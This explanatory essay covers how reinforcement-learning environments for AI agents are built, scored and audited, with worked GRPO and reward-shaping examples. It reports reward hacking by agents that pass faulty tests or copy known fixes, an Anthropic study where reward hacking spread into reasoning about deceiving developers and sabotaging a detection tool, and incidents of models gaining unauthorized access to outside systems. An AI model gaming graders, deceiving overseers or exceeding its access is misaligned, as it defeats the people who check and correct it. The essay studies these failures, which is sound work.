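# Where learning agents get their training environments: human authors and judges, or outcomes in the real world

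## What is a training environment, and where do people enter it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by scoring its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. The agent observes what follows from each action and uses a rule, called its policy, to choose the next one. In a language model, the network's numerical weights determine the policy, so training the agent means changing the weights.

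A training environment consists of the actions open to the agent, the world those actions affect and the tasks set in that world. Usage varies, even among the companies that now sell environments. Textbooks count the reward function as part of the environment, whereas builders often bundle it with the task, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the trade for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. The classic applications were games and control problems, where an agent takes thousands of small steps in a simulator that a researcher can reset freely (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). A language model that repairs software or fills in spreadsheets has no ready-made environment, so somebody has to supply one.

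### One attempt at one bug

Suppose a program for exporting customer lists crashes whenever a name contains an apostrophe. A user reports the crash, and an agent has to fix it. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an open language model with 72 billion parameters on 7,249 similar repair jobs, and their design shows every part of the loop.

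The task is an instruction together with a starting state. Here the instruction is the text of the bug report, and the starting state is a copy of the code from before the repair, inside a sandbox (an isolated computer system). The agent's actions are commands, and its observations are the outputs the sandbox returns. For example, it might search the code for the word "export" and get back the matching lines. It then opens a file, runs the export with the name O'Brien, reads the error message, edits two lines and tries again. It chooses each command based on all the previous commands and outputs. A "submit" command ends the attempt. The grader, which can be a program, model or person, then turns the attempt into a score. In this case the grader is a program that runs tests on the altered code. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not, and the agent gets no reward before the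 final step.

*Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes OpenEnv, a simple open-source interface between an agent and its environment. One call starts an attempt. Another submits an action and returns the observation, the reward and whether the attempt is over. A word game and a calendar assistant can use the same calls, but each environment's author still has to decide which actions are valid, what the agent may see and when the work is complete.

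Even a reward of 0 or 1 needs care, because a zero can have several causes. The agent may have written a bad patch (a set of changes to code) or used up its budget of turns halfway through a good one, or the sandbox may have failed to start. *SWE-Master* (2026), an account of another bug-fixing agent, reports that about 20% of attempts ran out of budget and scored zero despite partial progress, which eventually made training collapse. The designers then made the agent submit whatever it had when the budget ran out. They also excluded from scoring every task whose sandbox did not start, since those zeros did not reflect the agent's work.

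### How scores change the policy

A single reward of 1 gives little guidance, because the agent might solve that task every time. Many current systems therefore compare several attempts at the same task. The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well the agent should expect to do; GRPO uses the average score of the group in its place. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

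*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the agent tries to fix the apostrophe bug eight times and succeeds twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The training program assigns each attempt's advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the agent wrote in that attempt. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the two successes more probable and those of the six failures less probable, with a limit on the size of each update.

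If a successful attempt included ten pointless searches, those searches receive +1.73 too. Golubev and colleagues say that assigning a single value to thousands of tokens can make the updates noisy and inefficient, and they list rewards for intermediate progress as one possible remedy.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight succeed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation sets the size of the update, which is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the group is unanimous, meaning that every attempt gets the same result. With a success rate *p* and a group of size *G*, the chance of a unanimous group is *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. For a task that the agent solves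 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight are unanimous. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44%. One variant of the method, which *DAPO* (2025) describes, discards these groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. Another, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the earlier example would be +0.75 and −0.25, but unanimous groups still produce no update.

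A task's usefulness therefore depends on what the agent can currently do, so a stock of tasks becomes less useful as the agent improves. During reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues sampled ten attempts per task and dropped attempts with zero advantage. Partway through, they also removed the tasks that the agent now solved about two-thirds of the time and those it had never solved. Their model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, rose from 11% to 20% after it was trained to imitate 6,548 of its own successful attempts, and then to 39% after reinforcement learning.

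The comparison also assumes on-policy data, meaning experience produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. Golubev and colleagues broke this condition by accident. An upgrade to the software that generated the attempts switched on a filter that removed unlikely tokens, so the attempts no longer came from exactly the policy being updated. Test scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten rounds of training, and recovered when the team turned the filter off. Discarding data selectively can do similar harm. The agent was often repeating itself in attempts that overran the length limit, so discarding those attempts removed the penalty for repetition.

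### Four roles for people

Human beings appear in this loop in four capacities, and the phrase "humans in the loop" can refer to any of them.

Some people create the tasks and the world. According to Epoch AI, the human contributions to one SWE-bench task include the issue description, the original repair, the tests that came with it, and older tests that must still pass. Golubev and colleagues drew on 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 public code repositories, so most of the people who created them were programmers maintaining their own software. The researchers then selected from these tasks, for instance by running each task's tests 50 times and discarding those that gave inconsistent results.

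A judge looks at an attempt and rates it. No person did this during the training run, because the tests produced the score. A participant is someone affected by the result. In the example, that would be whoever has to export the customer list next Monday, but a sandbox contains no such person.

Finally, someone sets the objective by deciding what the reward should measure. This role is easy to overlook because it can take only a line of arithmetic. Golubev and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward once an attempt passed a certain number of steps. The penalty rose linearly to 1 at the maximum number of steps, so a correct repair that used every permitted step scored 0, the same as a quick failure. That may be a sensible way to encourage speed, but someone had to decide how much speed matters, because a test suite can't determine that.

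Each role can be removed while the others stay. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), nobody writes the individual tasks. The system inserts a bug into an existing codebase and weakens the tests that would have caught it. A solving agent then tries to fix the bug, and receives a reward of +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The system uses failed repairs to create harder bugs. *SWE-World* (2026) replaces the working sandbox with two trained models. One predicts what each command would have returned, and the other predicts the verdict on the finished patch. The tasks still come with a repository, a bug report and tests. A company that trained its agent on repairs requested by customers would not need task authors, but its customers would become participants. In all of these designs, a person still sets the objective.

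### Three rewards for the same repair

The agent can earn its reward for the apostrophe patch if a reviewer reads and approves it, if the tests pass, or if the crash does not come back once the patch is in use.

The reviewer's approval is a person's rating. In large-scale training, the rating usually reaches the agent through a reward model, which is trained to predict the score a person would give, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the rater has not seen what the patch does in use, the rating is a forecast, which critics of the practice call human prejudgement. The tests are a final-result check, which scores the end state of a task inside an environment that people have authored. The absence of further crashes is a real-world outcome signal, a measurement of what happened outside the training system because of, or after, the agent's action.

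Verma separates the first two kinds by their judge, which is a learned model in one and a program in the other. This is a good first approximation, but it can mislead because the reward model in *SWE-World* is a learned judge that stands in for a set of tests. It is more useful to ask where the score ultimately comes from. The second and third kinds are even easier to confuse. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding agents, describes scoring actions by their "real-world effect" in a software project that may be simulated. Code in a sandbox really runs, but whoever wrote the tests chose in advance what to check, and nobody depends on the result.

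Four invented patches for the apostrophe bug show how the scores can come apart.

| Patch | Reviewer | Tests | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault by duplicating code the project already has | Rejects | Pass | No further crashes |
| Handles the straight apostrophe in the bug report but not the curly one that many phones type | Approves | Pass | Crashes continue |
| Repairs the fault, but names a new function differently from what the tests expect | Approves | Fail | No further crashes |
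| Silently leaves out every customer whose name has an apostrophe | Rejects | Pass, if they check only that the export finishes | No further crashes |

The third row is a known nuisance: Golubev and colleagues removed tasks in which the agent would have had to guess particular names.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the gap between reviewers and tests. Four active maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a human or a machine had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these were only untidy, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. The agents had no chance to revise after criticism, as a human contributor would, and the newest model in the sample dates from 2025. The figure is therefore a poor guide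 to what current agents can do, but it is better evidence of how well the tests predict a reviewer's decision.

The reviewers' standards also varied: when METR gave them human-written patches that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68%. The estimate of one half already adjusts for this. Tests can also err by rejecting a valid patch, which happened in one of the 27 issues that METR checked. The study did not follow any patch into use, so it does not show whether the reviewers or the tests better predict which repairs last.

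### Proxies and reward hacking

All three rewards are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people want, which here is an export that works for every customer. Reward hacking means obtaining a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The patch that leaves customers out is an example. The reviewer objects to it, but it can pass a careless test and it brings the crash count to zero, so in this case the real-world signal is no better protected than the authored test.

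*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea formally. A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. If the agent may adopt any policy, including partly random ones, every pair of proxy and true reward is hackable unless one of the two is constant and so ranks all policies equally. The result leaves open how often training finds policies that exploit the proxy.

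*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice, in which reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than its starting policy earned. Under this definition, a proxy can be badly wrong in situations that the starting policy seldom or never reaches. A test that checks only whether the export finishes may work well enough while ordinary programmers write the patches, since few of them would delete customers to stop a crash. But an agent in training makes many attempts, and training reinforces whichever ones pass.

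## How do people build training environments, and where do these fail?

Companies that develop large models build some training environments themselves and buy others from specialist firms. The trade is secretive, and the fullest public account of it comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published by early 2026. They gathered views from 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing, at environment start-ups, the largest AI companies and newer, smaller laboratories. Four others only checked whether the findings were plausible. Barber and Denain quote these people anonymously and do not explain how they chose them. Some of the 18 sell environments, so they have an interest in how buyers think about price and quality. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how builders work than of what a typical environment costs.

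### From a copy to a usable task

Builders usually start by copying something that people already use. For office work, this may be a website or application, such as Airbnb, Excel or the Bloomberg terminal. They fill the copy with realistic listings, prices or messages and give the agent a way to operate it. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe builders who connect several copies, so that a simulated colleague can request a change over a messaging app while the agent is halfway through a programming task. Many copies are poor. One researcher at an AI laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that builders often have a language model hastily generate a buggy website that is useless for training.

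For programming, the copy is a code repository. Kourabi and Patel trace the steps behind SWE-rebench, the public collection from which Golubev and colleagues drew their tasks. Its makers started with about 450,000 proposed code changes and selected those that resolved a described problem and came with tests. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each repository, and a program then ran the tests before and after the original repair. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the repair, all the failing tests passed after it, and no other test broke. This left under 5% of the original pool. The procedure shows that the original repair passes the tests, but it can't show that a different correct repair would pass or that a bad one would fail.

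An author then writes the instruction and the grader. If the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, the grader can compare the agent's answer with the right one. If several answers are acceptable, a specialist may write a rubric, a list of criteria for a person or model to apply. Software engineers build the replicas, but finance professionals, doctors and lawyers often supply the tasks and the expected solutions.

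These tasks can be elaborate. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a benchmark from Halluminate, a start-up that builds environments for financial work. Deal professionals wrote the benchmark's 88 tasks from anonymized private-equity transactions. In one task, the agent had to amend a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, and work out which instructions later messages had overruled. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% across the benchmark.

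Small differences in wording can change how much of a task the agent has to do. If an instruction names the exact calendar to use, for example, the agent doesn't have to work out which one is meant. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that agents in Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment, succeeded about 90% of the time when instructions gave the exact calendar identifiers, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

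Next, a second person attempts the task without seeing the solution. Builders call this a blind solve, and they need it because an agent that always fails doesn't show whether the task is hard or impossible. If the agent's true success rate is 2%, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so 64 failures in a row are weak evidence that the task is broken. A successful blind solve shows that the instruction contains enough information and that the grader accepts at least one honest solution.

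The builder also has to choose how difficult to make the tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. When successes are this rare, the agent has to attempt each task many times. At a rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 15% of the time, compared with 73% for a group of 64. Once the rate reaches about 70%, a laboratory might discard the task. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks that the agent currently solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, because practice on the easier ones may help it learn the hardest. For the same reason, another wanted tasks to have skills in common.

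Builders have to recalibrate their environments whenever the model improves. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that the complexity of his company's environments has to double roughly every six to eight months for them to remain useful. Wu sells these environments, and his estimate comes from his own business.

Finally, builders look for ways an agent could hack the reward. An agent might look up the solution online, or open a later version of the repository that already contains the fix. Blocking one exploit often means changing both the task and the grader, then running more attempts to see what the agent tries next. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of a good environment.

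### What a task costs, and what a poor one wastes

Most interviewees who discussed prices put a single task at $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. Kourabi and Patel say a website replica usually costs about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product as complex as Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, so a $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each. Buyers who want exclusive use pay roughly four to five times as much.

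The computing needed to train on a task may cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, made an estimate for Mechanize, a company that sells environments. They assumed that each attempt would use 500,000 tokens, that a token would cost what customers then paid for output from the model Grok 4 ($15 per million), and that each training run would make 64 attempts. They also assumed that a laboratory would use every task in five runs:

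500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 × 5 = $2,400.

Barber and Denain cite this figure as an estimate of what laboratories spend, but it was a projection made in August 2025 for about a year later. Erdil and colleagues estimated that the average attempt in August 2025 used about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480. They also price tokens at what a developer could earn by selling the computing to customers, which may be well above the cost of running the model.

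A commenter on the Alignment Forum, jsd, gave a much lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's figure of 320 attempts is within jsd's range for the number of attempts, so the two estimates differ almost entirely because Mechanize puts the cost of each attempt at $7.50.

Suppose a laboratory buys 1,000 tasks at $200 each and spends Mechanize's figure of $2,400 in computing on each one. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, the agent learns nothing from them, and the laboratory wastes $720,000 of computing, more than three times the $200,000 it paid for all the tasks. A grader that accepts bad work can do more damage, because the computing then strengthens the wrong behaviour.

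Erdil and colleagues infer that laboratories will buy fewer, better tasks from full-time specialists and move away from automatic generation and low-paid contractors. The waste is real, but their conclusion doesn't quite follow from it. A laboratory can drop a hopeless task after one run instead of five, and language models can now write and check some environments, which lowers the price of an environment of a given quality.

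Newer figures cover companies and budgets more than the price of a task. In October 2026, Wu told Shao that Halluminate, with nine employees, had annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures (tens of millions of dollars), and that four of the top five American developers of closed models were paying customers. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, describes a company that simulates whole firms, including their codebases, support tickets and email. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that an executive at Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, said reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

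Total spending is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and that this will likely grow three to five times into 2026. Wing VC invests in Bespoke Labs, so it has no obvious reason to understate the market. The two figures could both be right if Anthropic discussed a budget that it did not spend, or if the larger figure covered more kinds of work.

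### How often are the graders wrong?

Two OpenAI audits in 2026 measured how often human-written tests misjudge code. The audits covered benchmarks, but people build many training tasks from repositories in the same way.

The first audit covered SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created this benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500, so its tasks had already received more scrutiny than an automatic pipeline provides. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. In another 26, the tests checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned.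 The remaining seven had other flaws.

One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the instruction never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Another task came from a code change that fixed three separate problems, and its tests checked all three even though the instruction described only one.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI sampled, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason such a model fails. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%. The sampling also missed tasks with tests that accept bad work, because the model appears to succeed on them.

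Sellers of environments face the same difficulty when they select for hard tasks. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises tasks chosen from those the best models still fail. This is a sensible way to find useful training material, but without careful checking it also selects impossible tasks.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer study. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks). In a second review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks received no detailed review, so both figures could be too low.

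This audit could also find tests that were too lenient, because the filter covered successful attempts as well as failures. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent review, the widest gap between the two reviews. The scores also suggest that some passes were undeserved. The leading models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the set.

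A model can pass a broken task because the tests check too little, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has seen the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In its earlier audit, OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instruction didn't mention, but the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. If the task had been used for training, the reward would have reinforced that recall.

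People wrote these tests to check one change to their own software, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and were not trying to define every acceptable repair. The audits are therefore strong evidence against reusing such tests without checking them, but weaker evidence about graders that specialists write for training and then try to break.

Purpose-built graders fail too. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an environment in which a model had to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The grader checked the structure of the drawing and rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model had not learned to draw the bird. The developers added a second model to judge the picture, but its scores gave the drawing model too little guidance to improve.

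More review would catch more faults, but it takes a lot of labour. In OpenAI's first audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, which made at least 828 reviews. The second audit required 1,430. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that they could find experts fairly easily, but that it was hard to manage them, keep them motivated and make sure they did not hand the work to a language model. One founder said the industry's main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling up. AI reviewers can reduce the labour, although in OpenAI's second audit they classed fewer tasks as broken than the engineers did.

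### What an agent learns from a faulty grader

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study published in November 2025, Anthropic tested whether a bad grader does harm beyond teaching an agent to cheat at one kind of task. The researchers gave a pretrained model knowledge of several ways to cheat at programming tasks, either through extra training on synthetic documents or through the prompt. They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs, chosen because the cheats worked there. One cheat ended the test program early with a code that signals success. Another returned an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with.

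The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to behave badly in situations unlike the training tasks. It reasoned about deceiving its developers and cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios. When the researchers asked it to work on code from their own project, it tried in 12% of attempts to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

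Three remedies worked. The most direct was to stop the cheating, by closing the loopholes or penalizing their use. Another was to vary the safety training so that it covered more than ordinary chats. The third was inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers think that a model trained to cheat against instructions comes to associate cheating with being misaligned in general, and that permission breaks this association.

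The study shows that such a spread can occur in environments a company really uses, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose vulnerable environments. Inoculation prompting also doesn't change the grader, so the model still doesn't learn to do the task properly.

### The people and situations an author leaves out

Even a perfect grader would measure success only in the environment its author imagined. Kantrowitz describes builders preparing an agent for banking websites by laying out almost every conceivable step, and reports Scale AI's view that what agents learn this way carries over to unfamiliar situations only to a limited extent.

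Other people are especially difficult to simulate. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, considers the user harder to simulate than the computer. An author can script a customer or have a language model play one, and Barber and Denain found growing interest in tasks where the agent talks with a user over several exchanges. But a simulated customer usually has a fixed goal and gives relevant answers. The real customer who reported the apostrophe bug might write "export is broken again", stop replying for an hour, and later turn out to have wanted a different file format.

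Authors can put some of this disorder into a task. Scale AI sells environments with missing or conflicting information, where the agent has to ask a question before acting. The superseded emails in Halluminate's contract task have a similar purpose. The gap in Calendar Gym between 90% and 40% suggests that such details matter a lot. But someone has to think of each complication before the agent can practise on it.

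### Why builders use them anyway

Authored environments can do several things that real settings can't. The first is to reset, which allows the many attempts from the same starting state that the group comparison needs. A sandbox can present the apostrophe bug 64 times in the same form, whereas a real customer reports it once, and the first successful repair changes the situation for every later attempt.

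A builder can also run copies of an environment in parallel. Kourabi and Patel report that some laboratories, including the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, can run more than 10,000 instances at once. The software records every action and observation, so developers can find out why an attempt scored as it did, repair the grader and repeat the run. The OpenAI audits depended on this kind of access, which let reviewers compare the instruction, the tests, the original repair and the models' attempts.

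Mistakes in these environments also do little harm. An article in IEEE Spectrum compares the environments to classrooms in which machines can experiment and fail. If an agent deletes a customer database in a sandbox, it deletes only a copy, and the data is restored before the next attempt. This is a strong reason to keep an agent away from real customers early in training, when most of its attempts fail.

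This advantage depends on the sandbox being closed. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. It found three by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. These were tests of finished or nearly finished models, not training runs, but a training sandbox with the same fault would carry the same risk. The scan missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, in those transcripts in August 2026 while assembling material for METR.

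## What do intermediate rewards based on human judgement add, and what do they distort?

If an agent takes a hundred steps and receives one score at the end, it can't tell from the score which steps mattered, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

Suppose each of the hundred steps has a 2% chance of containing a fatal mistake. The attempt then succeeds 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of the time, and a failed attempt contains 2.3 mistakes on average. GRPO makes all hundred steps of a failed attempt less probable, including the 97 or 98 sound ones. Sound steps also appear in successful attempts, so the updates are roughly right on average, but it takes many attempts for the errors to average out. Real success rates can be similarly low. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to work at a command line, and one of them often solved the task in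 fewer than 15% of attempts.

An intermediate reward scores a step before the final result is known. The score can come from the outcomes of similar attempts or from a person's judgement of the step.

### Learned estimates and human opinions

A value function estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given situation onwards:

*V*(*s*) = the expected total of future rewards from situation *s*, if the agent keeps following its current policy.

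If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *V*(*s*) is the chance of success from *s*. Suppose an agent fixes the apostrophe bug 25% of the time. Once it has reproduced the crash with the name O'Brien, its chance might be 40%, and if it then edits the wrong file, 10%. Reproducing the crash raised the chance of success by 15 percentage points, and the bad edit lowered it by 30. A model can learn such estimates from records of past attempts by predicting from each situation whether the attempt eventually succeeded. The second model in PPO makes these estimates.

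A reviewer who rates an agent's intermediate steps gives an opinion about whether they were sensible. If a rating is too high, the reward stays too high until someone compares the ratings with results, whereas later failures lower a value function's estimate when it is too high.

Reviewers can know things that the outcomes don't reveal. For example, if a careless test misses that an edit drops customers from an export, a value function learned from that test would rate the edit highly, but a reviewer could catch the mistake. Reviewers can also rate the first attempt, whereas a value function is of little use until the records contain some successes, because before then it predicts failure everywhere.

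### Why some bonuses pay an agent to go in circles

Long before language models, researchers gave learning agents extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The agents sometimes pursued these bonuses instead of the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses can be added without changing which behavior is optimal.

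Suppose a repair starts with five failing tests, and the developer gives the agent a reward of +1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. Once three tests pass, the agent can undo a good edit, so that one test fails again, and then redo it for another +1. Doing this ten times earns 10, whereas fixing the last two tests earns 2 plus the final reward of 1.

Ng and colleagues' remedy is to attach a number Φ(*s*), called the potential, to every situation, and to pay for the change in it. For a step from situation *s* to situation *s*′, the bonus is

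*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 1 and the number of passing tests as the potential, the loop no longer pays:

| Step | Tests passing | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a good edit | 3 → 2 | 0 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Redo it | 2 → 3 | +1 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| Whole loop | 3 → 3 | +1 | 0 |

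The bonuses cancel in any loop, since each potential is added once and subtracted once. Over a whole attempt, they add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). When γ = 1, the designer must also give every ending the same potential, usually zero. Otherwise, an agent that gave up with four tests passing would keep a bonus for them. Every attempt from the same start then receives the same total bonus, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best.

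The theorem guarantees that a policy that is optimal with the bonuses is also optimal without them. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that did not have this form.

The guarantee assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. It also takes the original reward as given, so if the tests accept a bad patch, potential-based bonuses preserve the agent's incentive to write it. The theorem covers which policy is best, not how quickly the agent will find it, and a badly chosen potential can slow learning.

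A person can supply the potential, for example by estimating how close each situation is to a finished repair. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, these bonuses lead to the same updates as using the potential for the agent's initial value estimates. Used this way, the person's judgement gives the agent a starting estimate that it can revise with experience.

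For GRPO, however, a potential adds nothing if the designer sums the bonuses over each attempt. All the attempts in a group start from the same situation, so each receives the same total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Potentials help only when the training method credits steps separately. Most human ratings of steps aren't based on a potential. If a rater gives +1 to every sensible step, an attempt earns more by including more sensible steps.

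### Experiments with human-labelled steps

Mathematics was well suited to testing step ratings, because a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line. The experiments compared process reward models, which learn from labels on individual steps, with outcome reward models, which learn only from whether each complete solution reached the right answer.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the reasoning contained a mistake. In every case, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and the system selected one.

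| Training and selection | Wrong final answer | Wrong reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, selection by outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, selection by process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning and selection with outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
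| Imitation, then reinforcement learning and selection with process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitating people's solutions, but more of them rested on bad reasoning. One solution included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct total. When a reward model was used, it made little difference whether the model had learned from steps or outcomes. The remaining differences in reasoning errors were well within the disagreement between raters.

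Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognizing a bad step is probably easier than working out the answer, so the model learned to check steps without training on step labels. The researchers warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

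*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about step labels. The researchers, at OpenAI, used models built from GPT-4 and the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model had rated highly, since the model must have missed at least one mistake in each.

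The resulting process reward model chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from newer mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They labelled the same sets of solutions in three ways: by the large process reward model's verdict on each step, by its verdict on the whole solution, and by checking the final answer. The models trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues used a model trained on human labels as the judge because hiring people to label everything again would have cost too much.

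The studies conflict less than they appear to. Lightman and colleagues had about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues. Their curves suggest that a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which is roughly what Uesato and colleagues found. Lightman and colleagues also used harder problems. When most solutions contain an error somewhere, a label that locates the error is much more informative than one that only marks the solution wrong.

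Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to select among solutions from a fixed model, while Uesato and colleagues also trained the model that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores. After that training, final-answer error was 12.9% with step labels and 12.7% with outcome labels. The best early evidence for human step labels therefore comes from selecting answers, and it doesn't settle whether the labels are a good reward for training. Both teams also argued that judging steps is safer, and Google DeepMind later developed this argument in its MONA method.

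In the first phase of a data collection project at OpenAI, labellers chose among alternative next steps, and the solution continued from a step they rated positive or, if there was none, from a neutral one. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made hardly any progress, much like the agent that circles between checkpoints. In the second phase, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and had labellers stop at the first mistake.

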